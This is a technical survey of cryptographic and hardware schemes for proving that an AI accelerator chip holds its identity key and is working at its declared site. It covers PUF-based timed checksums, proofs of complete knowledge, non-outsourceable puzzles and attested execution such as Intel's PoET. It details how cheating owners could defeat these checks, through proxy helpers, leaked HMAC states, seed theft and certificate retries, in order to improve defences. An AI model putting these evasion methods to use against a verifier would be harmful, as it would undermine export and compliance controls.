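When the device has read every block at least once, it returns the final checksum. Computing K and reading memory must proceed together, since K depends on the blocks read so far and the addresses depend on K. The functions G and S can be simple and fast, since the unpredictability comes from K.

Line 2 uses the output from the previous step so that K can run while the device reads memory. The shorter version of the paper, published under the same title (Sadeghi, Schulz and Wachsmann, 2011), uses the output from the current step instead. Using the previous output halves the number of times a distant helper has to wait, because address aᵢ then depends on the checksum from two steps earlier. The helper can have two steps in progress at once, and each round trip covers both. With a round trip of 1 millisecond,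 40,000 steps would delay the helper by 20 seconds instead of 40. A designer who relies on this delay should therefore use the current output, even though the honest device will run more slowly.

Adding K also makes the reads less even. Schulz and colleagues use the example of SCUBA, an earlier attestation scheme for sensors, whose generator steps through all 65,536 of its states before repeating. Mixing in K's output makes the generator jump between states at random. If there were a separate block for each state, reading every block at least once would take about 765,000 random reads on average. This matters when a single altered block could hide malicious code, but much less when the verifier only checks whether the memory is there. If a tenth of the memory is missing, 100 random reads will all miss the gap in only about one in 37,000 tests.

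For an AI chip, the loop shows that memory with the right contents is close to the key, but it barely tests the compute engine. The loop reads one block at a time, so its speed depends on how quickly the memory responds to a single request. Ordinary server memory responds at least as quickly as an accelerator's, so a cheap board with enough of it could pass. A test of the accelerator would have to use each key output to select thousands of blocks at once, then have the compute engine fetch them together and use them in a heavy calculation.

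Filling the memory with random-looking data prevents compression, but if each block can be generated independently from a short seed, a board with almost no memory can recreate blocks on request. To prevent this, either the verifier has to send the whole contents, or recreating a block has to take much longer than reading it.

### What a helper has to send

Schulz and colleagues calculate how much time an attacker loses by moving the checksum to another machine. They give the attacker a helper that does the software part instantly. On the honest device, K and the software part run side by side and take equally long, so the instant helper gains nothing: it still has to wait for K. It also has to send K's input to the device and receive the output in every step. For n steps, this adds

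extra time = n × (input bits + output bits) / external bandwidth

The example is a sensor with a 250 kbit/s radio and a 115.2 kbit/s wired connection. SCUBA runs 40,000 steps on it in 2.87 seconds, so K has to give about 14,000 answers per second. Each answer takes a 160-bit checksum as input and returns 20 bits, so the attacker has to move about 7 million bits, which adds 19.26 seconds to the 2.87.

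That estimate is too favourable to the verifier. In the same example, a public function shrinks K's input from 160 bits to 20 to make K's answers easier to check. The helper can apply that function itself and send only the 20 bits. The traffic falls to 40 bits per step, or 1.6 million bits in all, and the extra time falls to about 4.4 seconds. The attacker then needs 7.3 seconds in total instead of 22. The attacker would still miss a strict deadline, but the margin shrinks from nearly seven times the honest running time to one and a half times.

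Keeping the full 160-bit input would not restore the margin, because SCUBA changes only 16 bits of the checksum in each step. The device can store the rest, so the helper need only send those 16 bits. The formula should count the fewest bits that one side must send for the other to continue, rather than the full length of the input.

| What crosses the link in each step | Bits | Extra time | Attacker's total (honest device: 2.87 s) |
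|---|---|---|---|
| Full checksum, 20-bit answer | 180 | 19.3 s | 22.1 s |
| Reduced input, 20-bit answer | 40 | 4.4 s | 7.3 s |
| Changed part of the checksum, 20-bit answer | 36 | 3.9 s | 6.8 s |
| Reduced input, 1-bit answer | 21 | 2.3 s | 5.2 s |

The last row comes from a suggestion by Schulz and colleagues to cut the answers to a single bit, which saves the verifier storage.

All four totals assume that K takes up the whole 2.87 seconds. If K were nearly instant, the attacker's total would be the transmission time alone, which is 2.3 seconds with 1-bit answers, so the attacker would finish before the honest device. Schulz and colleagues slow down a K that is too fast by chaining several queries, each depending on the last, until one output takes as long as the rest of the step. In a real design, the chaining has to happen inside the hardware, where the owner cannot skip it.

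A slow K also protects against a different shortcut. A 20-bit input has only about a million possible values, so the attacker could compute K on every input and send the helper the full list of outputs. At 14 kHz, this takes 74.85 seconds, and the attacker can make only 40,000 queries, about 4% of the list, within the honest running time. A modern root of trust is too fast to give this protection. Caliptra takes 0.775 microseconds per hardware MAC and would produce the full list in 0.8 seconds, so short inputs are safe only with a slow function.

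The formula counts sending time but not travel time. That makes sense for a sensor with a slow radio, but on data-centre links nearly all the delay is travel time. One-bit answers are then a weakness, because the helper can prepare for both possible answers. In the version that uses the current output, ten steps have 1,023 possible inputs, which the helper can send in one message of about 2.6 kilobytes. The board at the declared site looks up the first input, gets K's answer, follows the matching branch to the next input, and returns all ten answers together, so ten steps take only one round trip. The helper does about a hundred times the honest work, which is feasible if a step is a single memory read but not if each step keeps an accelerator busy. Answers of 128 bits prevent this attack in either case.

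### Re-seeding a fast generator

In practice K was more likely to be too slow. Schulz and colleagues cite a PUF that gives 200 answers per second, but SCUBA needs 14,000. They therefore use the slow function to seed a fast one. Every v steps, the device computes a new seed from K and the current input. In between, a fast pseudo-random function, also in hardware, calculates each output from the seed and the latest checksum. With two alternating PUFs, the device gets 400 seeds per second, so each seed lasts for 35 steps, or 2.5 milliseconds.

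An AI chip could use the same arrangement to combine slow signatures with a fast MAC circuit. Caliptra takes 2.3 milliseconds to sign, which would fit almost the same schedule.

Between re-seedings, the link to the slow function depends entirely on keeping the seed secret. If the owner's software can read each seed and send it to a helper, the helper can do 35 steps by itself, and the number of exchanges falls from 40,000 to 1,143. If a seed is as short as the 20-bit answers were, the extra time in the original example drops from 19.26 seconds to about 0.55 seconds. The time added by travel also falls by a factor of 35. Re-seeding is still better than using a single seed for the whole test, which would leave just one exchange.

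Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that re-seeding weakens the tie between the two halves of the loop. They would put the fast function in physically shielded hardware. If the shield works, an owner who controls only software never sees a seed, so the re-seeding interval doesn't matter for that owner. Frequent re-seeding helps against an owner who can probe the chip, because each stolen seed stops working after 2.5 milliseconds.

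### How the verifier predicts the answers

The verifier has to know what K would have answered, while the owner must not. There are three ways to arrange this.

**A secret model.** Some PUFs compare how fast signals travel along different paths. The manufacturer can measure those delays, build a mathematical model of the circuit, and give the model to the verifier after permanently disabling the measuring interface. The model works for any number of tests, but anyone who steals it can imitate the chip. An attacker may also be able to build a model without stealing one. *PUFatt* (Kong, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2014) notes that machine learning can reproduce most PUFs of this type from a sample of their inputs and answers. The chip's owner is well placed to collect that sample, because the chip will answer as many queries as the owner's software makes.

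**Stored answers.** If nobody can model the PUF, the verifier can record its behaviour before the chip leaves the factory. The simplest method is to run complete tests and store each challenge with its final checksum. The verifier can then check a result by looking it up, but each challenge works only once, and the memory contents have to stay the same. One test a day for five years requires about 1,800 recorded tests, which would take about five hours of factory time per chip at 10 seconds each.

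The second method allows the memory contents to change, and it is the reason the inputs are 20 bits long. The verifier picks a random offset q, and K receives q and 20 bits from the checksum. In the factory, the verifier records K's answers to all 2²⁰ inputs for that offset, so during a test it can compute the loop for any memory contents. The owner doesn't learn q until the test starts, so cannot build the same list beforehand. Each offset can also be used only once. At 14 kHz and 20 bits per answer, 1,800 offsets would take about 37 hours to record and fill 4.7 gigabytes for each device.

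Schulz and colleagues also considered collecting new answers remotely after each successful test, using the final checksum as the encryption key. Dries Schellekens found a flaw: an attacker could record the encrypted messages, take over the device's software later, rerun the old challenge to recover the checksum, and decrypt everything. Schulz and colleagues' fix is a key exchange that leaves nothing useful to recover afterwards. This protects a sensor that was uncompromised when it collected the answers, but it doesn't help with an AI chip whose owner is the suspected cheat, because the owner's software would see the new answers as the device produced them.

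If the chip and the verifier share a key for a keyed hash, the verifier needs only that key to predict any answer. The answers have no noise, and inputs can be as long as the designer likes. This method has the drawbacks of MACs in general, and the same remedy works, namely a temporary key that the root of trust releases after the last step. A shared key seems the best choice for a chip that already has a root of trust.

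Unless it uses stored final checksums, the verifier has to repeat the whole loop in order, with the same memory contents. This is trivial for a sensor with a few kilobytes of memory, but for an accelerator with 80 gigabytes the verifier needs a comparable machine, unless the prover also commits to intermediate results that the verifier can spot-check.

### PUFatt

Schulz and colleagues left the PUF itself for later work. Kong and colleagues designed one from parts that a processor already contains. Two identical adders receive the same numbers at the same moment. For each output bit, manufacturing variation makes one adder slightly faster, and a small circuit records which signal arrives first. Carries move from the low bits to the high bits, so the result for one bit also depends on the bits below it. To make machine-learning attacks harder, additional circuitry combines eight raw responses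 into one 32-bit output and prevents software from reading the raw responses.

In each step, a function takes the PUF's output, updates the checksum and produces the PUF's next input. Kong and colleagues leave out the details of how the device chooses memory addresses. A designer who copies the scheme should make sure that the PUF's output affects the addresses, because if it affects only the checksum, the helper can read all the memory in advance.

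A useful PUF should give nearly the same answer each time on one chip and very different answers on different chips, ideally differing in half the bits. Kong and colleagues simulated 32-bit PUFs under varying temperature and voltage and built 16-bit versions on two programmable chips (FPGAs).

| Share of answer bits that differ | Simulation | Two FPGA boards |
|---|---|---|
| Same chip, repeated query, raw answer | 11.3% | 18.6% |
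| Different chips, raw answer | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| Different chips, combined output | 44.6% | 41.3% |

The simulated results look workable, but the FPGA results do not. The raw answers from two boards differed by almost exactly as much as repeated answers from one board. The combined outputs look better only because combining the answers magnifies small differences, including those caused by noise. The device therefore has to correct errors before it combines the answers, but any correction strong enough to remove one board's noise would also remove most of the difference between the two boards. Purpose-built silicon may do better, since the test used only two boards and their signal paths had to be tuned by hand.

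Noise is a bigger problem in a long chain than in a single identity check, because one uncorrected bit makes every later step wrong. For each 32-bit raw answer, the device produces 26 bits of "helper data" that let the verifier work out which noisy answer the device used. According to the paper, its error-correcting code can fix up to 16 wrong bits, but a code with those parameters is guaranteed to fix only 7. If errors are independent and occur at the simulated rate, about 2% of raw answers have more than 7 wrong bits. With eight raw answers per output, an honest chip would then fail within ten steps about 85% of the time.

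Even at the paper's own failure rate of 1.5 in 10 million, an honest chip would fail about one test in 20 if that rate applies to each raw answer, because a chain of 40,000 steps uses 320,000 raw answers. The chain would also need about 8 million bits of helper data, more than the traffic that was supposed to slow the attacker down in the 2011 example. For long chains, it makes more sense to use a PUF once, to recreate a fixed key when the chip starts, and to let a MAC circuit answer the key calls.

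Unlike a keyed hash, PUFatt makes it risky for an owner to speed up the processor's clock to hide extra work. The adders run on that same clock, so if it runs too fast, their answers may be recorded before the signals have settled and be wrong. This works only if the normal clock speed is already close to the adders' limit, and it doesn't prevent a faster machine elsewhere from helping. Against that attack, Kong and colleagues rely on the same bandwidth argument as the 2011 paper, and they report no experiment in which a helper tried to beat the deadline.

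### Later designs

The closest successor comes from NEUROPULS, a European project to build an AI accelerator that computes with light. *Security layers and related services within the Horizon Europe NEUROPULS project* (Pavanello, Marchand and colleagues, 2023) proposes an optical PUF that produces at least 5 gigabits per second, which would remove the need for re-seeding. The first PUF answer, combined with a timestamp, determines all the memory addresses. The device feeds each answer back into the PUF to get the next one, which it hashes together with the next piece of memory.

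The published protocol is impressively fast, but it omits the most important connection in the 2011 loop, which feeds the memory contents back into the PUF. A stripped board could therefore generate the whole chain of PUF answers by itself and send them to a helper in one batch. A batch of 40,000 answers of 128 bits would be 640 kilobytes. Feeding each hash into the next PUF query would fix this. The verifier would still need an accurate model of the PUF, and the design assumes a PUF with no errors.

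Soteria, a scheme for devices with quantum hardware, has a similar weakness. According to Laeuchli and Trujillo Rasua, the device in its version for ordinary memory queries a quantum PUF once and uses the answer as the seed for all the memory reads. A helper who receives that seed can do the rest of the computation. They conclude that Soteria does not meet its security goals, and they propose a replacement that resists a helper who is far enough away. The replacement also needs quantum hardware, so current accelerators cannot use it.

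Other recent work has moved away from keyed, timed checksums. *PUFBind* (2025) uses a PUF to authenticate programs on devices too small for a conventional security chip. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* returns to timing without a key, but timing alone cannot distinguish one chip from another of the same model. No one seems to have published a test of the full 2011 loop on an AI accelerator with a real helper trying to meet the deadline.

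## Proving that the key sits inside fast hardware

In the designs so far, the key stays in a small protected circuit, and the fast hardware has to wait for that circuit's output. Cryptographers working on vote selling and shared accounts have instead tried making the prover feed the secret itself into fast hardware, billions or trillions of times before a deadline, to show that a single machine holds the whole secret.

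### Secrets that nobody holds whole

An ordinary proof of knowledge shows that the prover can give answers that require a secret, but not that anyone can use the secret freely. *Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a voter, Alice, who creates her voting key inside an enclave, a part of a processor that runs known code and whose contents the machine's owner can neither read nor alter. Alice's enclave signs only ballots for Bob, so she can sell a briber a promise that she cannot break. She still passes any ordinary test that she knows her key, because the enclave computes the answers.

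A group can do something similar without an enclave by using multiparty computation (MPC), which lets several people calculate with a secret that none of them ever sees whole. Each person holds only a random-looking share of it. Subscribers could use MPC to share one account, for instance, without any of them learning the password. Dziembowski, Faust and Lizurej (2023), who named the field "individual cryptography", wanted to prevent this kind of misuse.

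A stripped board and an accelerator abroad also form a group that can answer a challenge together when neither could alone. Both teams rely on hidden computation being slow.

### A proof that exposes the key to its holder

The main protocol of Kelkar and colleagues uses a Bitcoin mining machine. The machine only computes hashes, and its input must be unencrypted, so whoever runs it can read the input.

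The protocol builds on a standard method, the Schnorr proof. Let k be the secret and gᵏ the public key, where g is a public element of a group of prime order q. The prover picks a random t and sends a = gᵗ. On receiving a number e, it replies with s = t + e·k mod q. The verifier can check s against a and the public key but cannot work out k, because t hides it. Two replies that use the same t, however, give the key away:

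k = (s − s′) / (e − e′) mod q

The protocol forces the prover to put many such replies into the mining machine while sending the verifier only one. A round goes like this:

1. The prover sends a = gᵗ.
2. The verifier sends a fresh random number c and starts the clock.
3. The prover picks some arbitrary data u, calculates e = H(u, c) and the reply s, and builds a block header (the short record that Bitcoin miners hash) from u and s.
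4. The mining machine hashes this header with one nonce, or trial number, after another. It is looking for a hash below a target, and may try only a fixed number of nonces per header.
5. If none works, the prover changes u, which changes e and s, and tries again.
6. The prover returns the winning header and nonce. The verifier checks the reply, the hash and the time.

The prototype used an old Antminer S9, which cost about $100 and calculated 13 trillion hashes per second. It had to succeed in more than 6 of 12 rounds. Each round lasted 12 seconds, the interval between blocks on the Ethereum blockchain, where the verifier's program ran. Each hash had a 1 in 70 trillion chance of success, and each header allowed about 1.1 trillion nonces.

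The machine uses up those nonces in 0.08 seconds, so it can try about 140 headers per round. Each header has a 1.6% chance of containing a solution, which gives the machine an 89% chance of winning the round. A prover who wants to keep the key hidden can try only one header per round and would pass the whole test about once in six billion attempts.

The proof assumes that nobody can hash this fast while hiding the input. Kelkar and colleagues estimate that an enclave on a top processor can compute about 67 million hashes per second, so matching the $100 machine would take about 190,000 such processors. They calculate that a cheat with 10,000 processors passes less than once in 10,000 tests, while an honest prover passes more than 99.9% of the time. With a newer machine that computes 154 trillion hashes per second, eight rounds of 5 seconds reduce the chances of passing a cheat and of failing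 an honest prover to less than one in a million each. Checking a proof on Ethereum cost about $118 in fees at October 2023 prices.

Kelkar and colleagues point out that the proof shows only that whoever runs the mining machine can read the key. That person need not be the one answering the verifier. The proof is still enough to discourage vote selling if Alice's voting key also controls her money, since she won't want to show it to a stranger.

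### Splitting the secret between machines

*On Security of Systems Built on Blockchains* (Lizurej, 2024) describes the individual-cryptography protocol in detail. The model has two kinds of hash, fast and slow. A machine computes a fast hash on its own hardware, so it must have the input. A slow hash runs under MPC or in an enclave, which keeps the input hidden, but a group of machines can compute only a limited number of these during the test. Lizurej proves that if the verifier accepts, then almost certainly the fast hashes of a single machine contain the whole secret.

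In the basic version, the verifier also knows the secret. The prover splits the secret into m blocks, k₁ to kₘ. Given the challenge c and a nonce W, it starts with Q = H(c, W) and then replaces Q with H(kⱼ, Q) for each block in order, repeating the full pass d times. An attempt succeeds if the last hash begins with z zero bits. With a 256-bit hash, the prover has to find 256 successful nonces. The verifier recomputes the hashes for only those 256 nonces, so it does far less work than the prover.

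The repeated passes prevent batching. With only one pass, a machine with the first half of the secret could start millions of chains and send all the intermediate values to a second machine, which would finish them. The model doesn't limit message size, so this would count as a single round of communication. With d passes, the machines need at least d rounds, much as a loop of n key calls requires a proxy to make n round trips. Lizurej considers it reasonable to assume that machines on the internet manage at most 1,000 rounds per second.

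The proof holds if the group has time for at most d − 1 rounds and 256 × 2ᶻ⁻³ slow hashes. Suppose the time limit is 5 seconds and the key fits in one block. Then d must be 5,001, and with z = 10 the honest prover needs about 1.3 billion hashes on average. *Autolykos* (Chepurnoy, Kharin and Meshkov, 2019) assumes a speed of about a billion hashes per second for mining. A graphics card that fast would finish in 1.2 seconds. The verifier needs only 1.3 million hashes.

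These settings allow cheaters 32,768 slow hashes. That may be enough against MPC, but one enclave at 67 million hashes per second can compute that many in half a millisecond. To cover a single enclave running for the full 5 seconds, z must rise to 24. The honest prover then needs over 4 trillion hashes per second, about 4,000 times the graphics card's rate and a third of the old mining machine's. Protection against enclaves therefore needs something close to mining hardware, which is what Lizurej suggests.

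### Half-finished hashes

Both protocols assume that fast hardware must have the secret to hash it. Whether this is true depends on how the hash function works. Most hash functions read a long input piece by piece and keep only a short running state, so anyone who has the state after the first piece can continue without knowing that piece. If a protocol calculated H(k₁, k₂, W) for many nonces W, one machine could process k₁ once and send the resulting state, typically 32 bytes, to a second machine, which could then calculate millions of these hashes without having k₁. Lizurej avoids this by using a function that takes in one short block at a time, such as the compression function inside an ordinary hash, and by mixing a changing value into every call.

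*On the Pitfalls of Modeling Individual Knowledge* (Ciszewski, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates practical attacks on the protocol of Kelkar and colleagues and on an earlier mining puzzle. Both schemes assume that hashing a long message is one indivisible operation, but real hash functions do not guarantee this. Bitcoin's mining hash allows a similar shortcut.

The layout of the $100 prototype suggests how such an attack could work. The prototype stores the reply s in a transaction, but the header that the mining chips hash contains only a 32-byte digest of the transactions. An enclave could calculate the digest itself and release only that. The chips would then search for nonces without receiving any of the replies that reveal the key. The old machine gets through about 3,000 versions of the header per second, so the enclave would need to prepare only a few thousand digests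 per second, which it could easily do.

Ciszewski and colleagues propose modified versions of both schemes that don't depend on the faulty assumption, and promise formal proofs in the full version of the paper. Their attacks show that a deadline alone doesn't force the secret into the fast hardware, because a cheat may need to hide only a small part of the work. The attacks don't contradict the idea that hidden hashing is slow.

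Chip designers can make the same mistake. HMAC, a common way to build a message authentication code from a hash function, processes the key first. The resulting hash states are the same for every message, and anyone who has them can compute valid tags without the key. With a 256-bit hash, they take up 64 bytes. If a driver can read them, the owner can send them abroad and make all later key calls there.

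### Fewer hashes in a fixed order

Kelkar and colleagues' proof and Lizurej's both require huge numbers of hashes because the prover can compute them in parallel. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) instead makes the prover compute them one after another, by embedding Kelkar and colleagues' proof in a "proof of sequential work", a calculation in which later steps need the results of earlier ones.

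This exploits MPC's main weakness, which is that the participants have to keep exchanging messages. If a joint hash takes even one round of communication, a group limited to 1,000 rounds per second can compute at most 1,000 chained hashes per second. Caliptra's MAC circuit, at 0.775 microseconds per call, could complete about 1.3 million calls per second. A fairly short chain is enough to tell the two apart, so D'Antona and colleagues think honest provers might manage with standard hardware.

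Making each hash depend on the one before does little against an enclave, which can run the chain at close to the processor's normal speed. Kelkar and colleagues had seen a further problem with sequential functions, which is that an enclave might do the early steps that involve the secret and leave the rest to faster, unprotected hardware. D'Antona and colleagues therefore offer a variant that needs a lot of memory throughout, which should be harder to run in an enclave. It is unclear how long that will remain true, because operators can already attest an Nvidia H200 together with a protected Intel virtual machine. A verifier should therefore not assume that protected hardware is slow or short of memory.

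### Making it dangerous to use a helper

Another way to prevent outsourcing is to let the helper steal from whoever hired it. Miller, Shi and colleagues proposed this in *Nonoutsourceable Scratch-Off Puzzles to Discourage Bitcoin Mining Coalitions* (2015) to break up mining pools, in which an administrator directs the work of many miners. The largest pool had recently held more than half of Bitcoin's mining capacity. In a non-outsourceable puzzle, anyone who can do the work can also take the reward, so an administrator cannot safely hire strangers. This is the earlier mining puzzle that Ciszewski and colleagues attacked.

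The cryptocurrency Ergo put the idea into practice. In its first mining algorithm, as Chepurnoy, Kharin and Meshkov describe it, a miner with secret key k also draws a one-time secret x. The miner fills a 2-gigabyte table with hashes that depend on the new block and on the public keys for k and x. Each nonce selects 32 entries from the table. If f is their sum, the miner calculates

v = f·x − k mod q

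and wins if v is below a target. A hired worker needs both secrets to calculate v. It would not help the administrator to keep the secrets and tell the worker only the values of v, because two of them give two equations with two unknowns. The worker could solve these for x and k and take the reward.

Ergo's miners also saved a lot of time by storing half-finished hashes. Filling the table took 25 seconds on an Nvidia GTX 1070. A miner that used another 5 gigabytes to store the state of each hash just before the new block's data came in could refill the table in about 50 milliseconds.

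Ergo dropped the scheme in the second version of its algorithm, which took effect at block 417,792, according to Bytwork's *ERGO Hard Fork*. Mining no longer required a private key, so ordinary pools could form. Ergo Platform's *Autolykos* gives two reasons for the change, one of which is that large players could get around the restriction with smart contracts, programs that hold and pay out money on a blockchain. Chepurnoy presented such a method in 2020, in *Bypassing Non-Outsourceable Proof-of-Work Schemes Using Collateralized Smart Contracts*. A worker who steals the reward stands to lose a deposit, so the method doesn't depend on trust.

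The other reason is that more than a year of experience had shown that the scheme was unattractive to small miners. Ergo aims for one block every two minutes, so a miner with a hundred-thousandth of the network's power would wait 139 days, on average, for a reward. Miners join pools to even out such income.

*Strongly Nonoutsourceable Scratch-Off Puzzles in Blockchain* (2023) similarly finds that no earlier puzzle of this kind could provide "strong" protection in real use, which would let a worker steal the reward without the pool knowing who did it. If the pool can identify the thief, it can punish them, which makes the threat of theft much weaker.

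Some distance-bounding protocols use the same threat to protect a location check. The verifier sends one-bit questions and times each one-bit reply, so a distant key holder answers too late. The holder might still help an accomplice near the verifier. In a common defence, the holder and the verifier both use their shared key k to derive a fresh random string a. The correct reply to a 0 is the next bit of a, and the correct reply to a 1 is the next bit of a ⊕ k, which is a with its bits flipped wherever k has a 1. To be ready for either question, the accomplice needs both bits, and comparing them reveals the corresponding bit of k.

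Holding back some of the answers doesn't help the holder much. If k has 128 bits and the holder withholds one of the two answers at 20 positions, the accomplice has a 3 in 4 chance of answering correctly at each of these positions, and about a 0.3% chance of answering correctly at all 20. But the accomplice still learns the other 108 bits of k and can find the missing 20 by trying about a million combinations.

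### What carries over to an AI chip

Deterrence fails, as Permacoin's threat of theft does, when one owner runs both machines. Lizurej excludes devices that belong to one person or stand very close together. An owner who rents the foreign accelerator from a stranger does run some risk, and a verifier could increase that risk by paying anyone who hands in a chip's identity key. But this would not affect smugglers who move their own chips.

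These schemes are also dangerous to copy, because they leak the key by design. Suppose the root of trust calculated the Schnorr replies with the identity key, and the owner's software passed them to the compute engine for hashing. After two replies, the owner could calculate the key with two subtractions and one division. Two values of v from Ergo's formula, or both strings from the distance-bounding protocol, would also reveal the key. A proof of complete knowledge succeeds when somebody can read the secret, which on an AI chip would mean that the key's protection had failed.

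The speed test could still be useful if the fast hardware could hash the key without letting software read it. The root of trust would send the key over private wires to a set of hashing circuits. Software would supply the challenge and the nonces and receive only the final hashes. But by the cryptographers' definition, this hardware is a fast enclave, and their proofs assume that no fast enclave exists. Passing the test would therefore no longer prove that one machine knows the whole secret. The verifier would have to trust the manufacturer's claim that the key cannot leave the hardware, and the timing would show only that the key is connected to circuits of a certain speed.

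Existing roots of trust are too slow for this. The example with 1.3 billion hashes in 5 seconds would need about 200 circuits as fast as Caliptra's MAC circuit, working in parallel. A manufacturer could add them, but every extra circuit that holds the key gives an owner another place to probe for it.

Fast hashing is also weak evidence of a working accelerator. The $100 mining machine hashes as fast as about 13,000 graphics cards running at a billion hashes per second each, but it cannot multiply matrices. If all the hashing circuits were in one corner of the chip, the chip could pass with its memory removed and its arithmetic units broken. A better design would place a keyed circuit next to each group of arithmetic units to hash their results, and the next piece of work would require each output. This would be the same loop of key calls, run many times in parallel.

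A speed test also cannot rule out copies of the key, which defeat it just as they defeat any loop of key calls. Lizurej's definition requires only that at least one machine know the secret, so ten machines that each hold a full copy would also satisfy it.

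## Running the challenge inside trusted hardware that holds the key

A fast enclave would invalidate the cryptographers' proofs, but a chip designer can use one. The proxy attack works because the root of trust signs any number its host gives it. If the root of trust would sign a result only for the code that computed it, the owner could not pass off another machine's result as the chip's. The chip would then need its identity key only once, at the end.

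### A signature that covers the program

Secure processors differ widely in design, but most offer the same basic service, called attested execution. The processor runs a program that the machine's owner cannot interfere with, then signs the program together with its output. Pass, Shi and Tramèr, in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, reduce this to two commands (leaving out a label for the session):

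1. *Install(prog)*: the processor stores the program with an empty memory and gives this copy a random identifier, eid.
2. *Resume(eid, inp)*: the processor runs the stored program on the input inp, which produces an output outp and updates the program's memory. It returns outp with the signature Sign(msk; eid, prog, outp), where msk is the manufacturer's secret key.

The owner can install any program, including one that copies its input to its output. But the hardware includes the program, or in practice a hash of it, in the signed message, so the verifier can see that the program isn't the approved one. Any code other than the approved program must therefore be unable to reach the signing path or unable to hide that it did. The approved program must also not accept a finished result from the host and have it signed, because the proxy attack would then work as before.

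The signature covers the program's output but not its input. If the program outputs only "finished", the verifier cannot tell which challenge it answered, so the program must copy the challenge c into its output.

A bigger problem for a chip test is that the basic model is anonymous. The model follows Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an enclave technology whose signatures show that some genuine processor ran the program, but not which one. A stripped board could forward the challenge to any genuine accelerator and return the reply. Pass and colleagues also consider a variant in which every chip signs with its own key, and a chip test needs that variant. The basic model also has no clock, so the verifier has to time the reply from outside, as in the plain protocol.

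In return, the test needs very little secrecy. Pass and colleagues also study "transparent" enclaves, whose data can leak to the owner. A performance challenge can still work despite such leaks, as long as the identity key stays secret and nobody can alter the computation.

Checking also takes little work, because a verifier that trusts the hardware checks one signature and needs no transcript or spot checks. But this relies entirely on the hardware behaving like the model, and Pass and colleagues do not claim that any existing processor does.

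### Proof of elapsed time

Intel's proof of elapsed time (PoET) is a good example of a system that relies on such signatures. Intel designed it to replace Bitcoin-style mining, and it became part of Hyperledger Sawtooth, an open-source blockchain platform that began with a code contribution in April 2016, according to the Linux Foundation's *Hyperledger Releases Hyperledger Sawtooth 1.0*. Instead of competing to compute hashes, each participating computer, or node, waits for a random time. The node with the shortest wait adds the next block. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Certificate Attacks Against Proof-of-Elapsed-Time And Their Countermeasures*, describe how Sawtooth does this:

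1. *Enrolment.* The node starts the PoET program in an SGX enclave, which generates a key pair and keeps the secret half. The node announces the public key with an attestation from the enclave. The other nodes check the attestation, which uses a "linkable" type of signature that reveals when two enclaves run on the same chip. A second enrolment from one chip replaces the first, and a new node has to sit out a set number of blocks.
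2. *Drawing a time.* The enclave calculates the waiting time as minimum − m × ln(u), where u is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on a secret in the chip and on the previous block's certificate. The average m is the target time between blocks multiplied by the estimated number of nodes.
3. *Waiting.* The enclave tells the node how long to wait, and the node waits outside the enclave.
4. *The wait certificate.* The node calls the enclave again. The enclave checks a counter meant to limit each draw to one certificate, reads a trusted clock and, if the time is up, signs a certificate.
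5. *Checking.* The other nodes check the signature against the enrolled key and accept the block with the shortest waiting time.

With a target of 20 seconds and 1,000 nodes, m is 20,000 seconds. A node waits more than five hours on average, but the shortest of the 1,000 waits averages about 20 seconds.

In case someone has broken into an enclave, the nodes also check whether anyone wins too often. If there are m′ blocks and each node should win a share p of them, the test calculates

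z = (wins − m′p) / √(m′p(1 − p))

and rejects a new block if z is above a cut-off. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security Analysis of Proof-of-Elapsed-Time (PoET)*, list cut-offs from 1.645 to 3.075. In a network of 100 nodes, each should win about 10 of every 1,000 blocks. The strictest cut-off allows 15 wins and the loosest 19, so a cheat could nearly double its share over that period. Over 100,000 blocks, even the loosest cut-off allows less than 10% extra.

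A wait certificate shows that time has passed on a genuine chip, but the chip does no work during that time. An old, slow processor's idle time therefore counts as much as a new one's. Zhang, Eyal and colleagues call this the stale chip problem in *REM*. They calculate that miners would do better to run farms of cheap, outdated processors than to mine on new ones that could be doing something useful. For the same reason, a verifier would learn nothing about a chip's compute engine from a test based on waiting.

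Wang and colleagues also found ways to cheat without breaking SGX. In Sawtooth 1.0.5, the waiting time depended on an address that the node supplied and nobody checked, so a node could try addresses until one gave a short wait. It could also delay the enclave's clock reading and start more copies of the enclave in the meantime. Each copy passed the counter check before any of them had increased the counter, so one wait produced many certificates. Each certificate contained a different random number that affected the next round's waiting times, so the node could publish the one that suited it best.

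Sawtooth 1.1 fixed both flaws but left a third. Because the enclave reveals the waiting time in advance, a node with a short wait can repeat the wait several times, check how each new certificate would affect the next round, and publish the best one. Wang and colleagues calculate that in a network of 100 nodes, this raises a cheating node's chance of winning the next round from 1% to 29%. Their calculation appears to treat the chance of making *at least* a given number of certificates as the chance of making *exactly* that number. Correcting this gives roughly 6%, which is still a large advantage.

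A chip test has no lottery to manipulate, but any attested program could have a flaw similar to the unchecked address. If the host chooses an input that the signature doesn't cover, the owner can keep trying values until one helps. The owner can also retry by restarting the program, unless a protected counter records each restart. SGX counters take 80 to 250 milliseconds to update, which is fast enough for one update per test but too slow for one per step.

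### How few broken chips are enough

Chen and colleagues found that to take over a PoET blockchain with n nodes, an attacker needs to compromise a share of the nodes proportional to only log log n / log n, whereas taking over Bitcoin requires more than half of the computing power. The share needed in PoET shrinks as the network grows.

The attack works because some honest nodes are lucky. Over a period in which an honest node produces one block on average, the luckiest of 1,000 nodes will probably produce five or six. If every compromised node produces that many, no statistical test can distinguish one from a lucky honest node. An attacker with only about 14–17% of the nodes then produces more blocks than all the honest nodes combined. In a network of a million nodes, the luckiest produces eight or nine blocks, and the attacker needs only 10 or 11% of the nodes.

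Luck evens out over time. If honest nodes average 100 blocks each, the luckiest of 1,000 produces about 133, and the attacker needs about 43% of the nodes. But an attacker who has to overtake the honest chain only once can attack over a short period. The version that Chen and colleagues examined also let a node use one waiting time for up to 25 blocks, which prolongs lucky streaks. They suggest making waiting times less variable, or rejecting blocks from a large share of the fastest nodes even if some of them are honest. *On Elapsed Time Consensus Protocols* (Bowman, Das and colleagues, 2021) later formally defined a simplified PoET and improved the statistical test.

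A verifier of AI chips is in a better position, because it checks each chip separately and chips don't compete.

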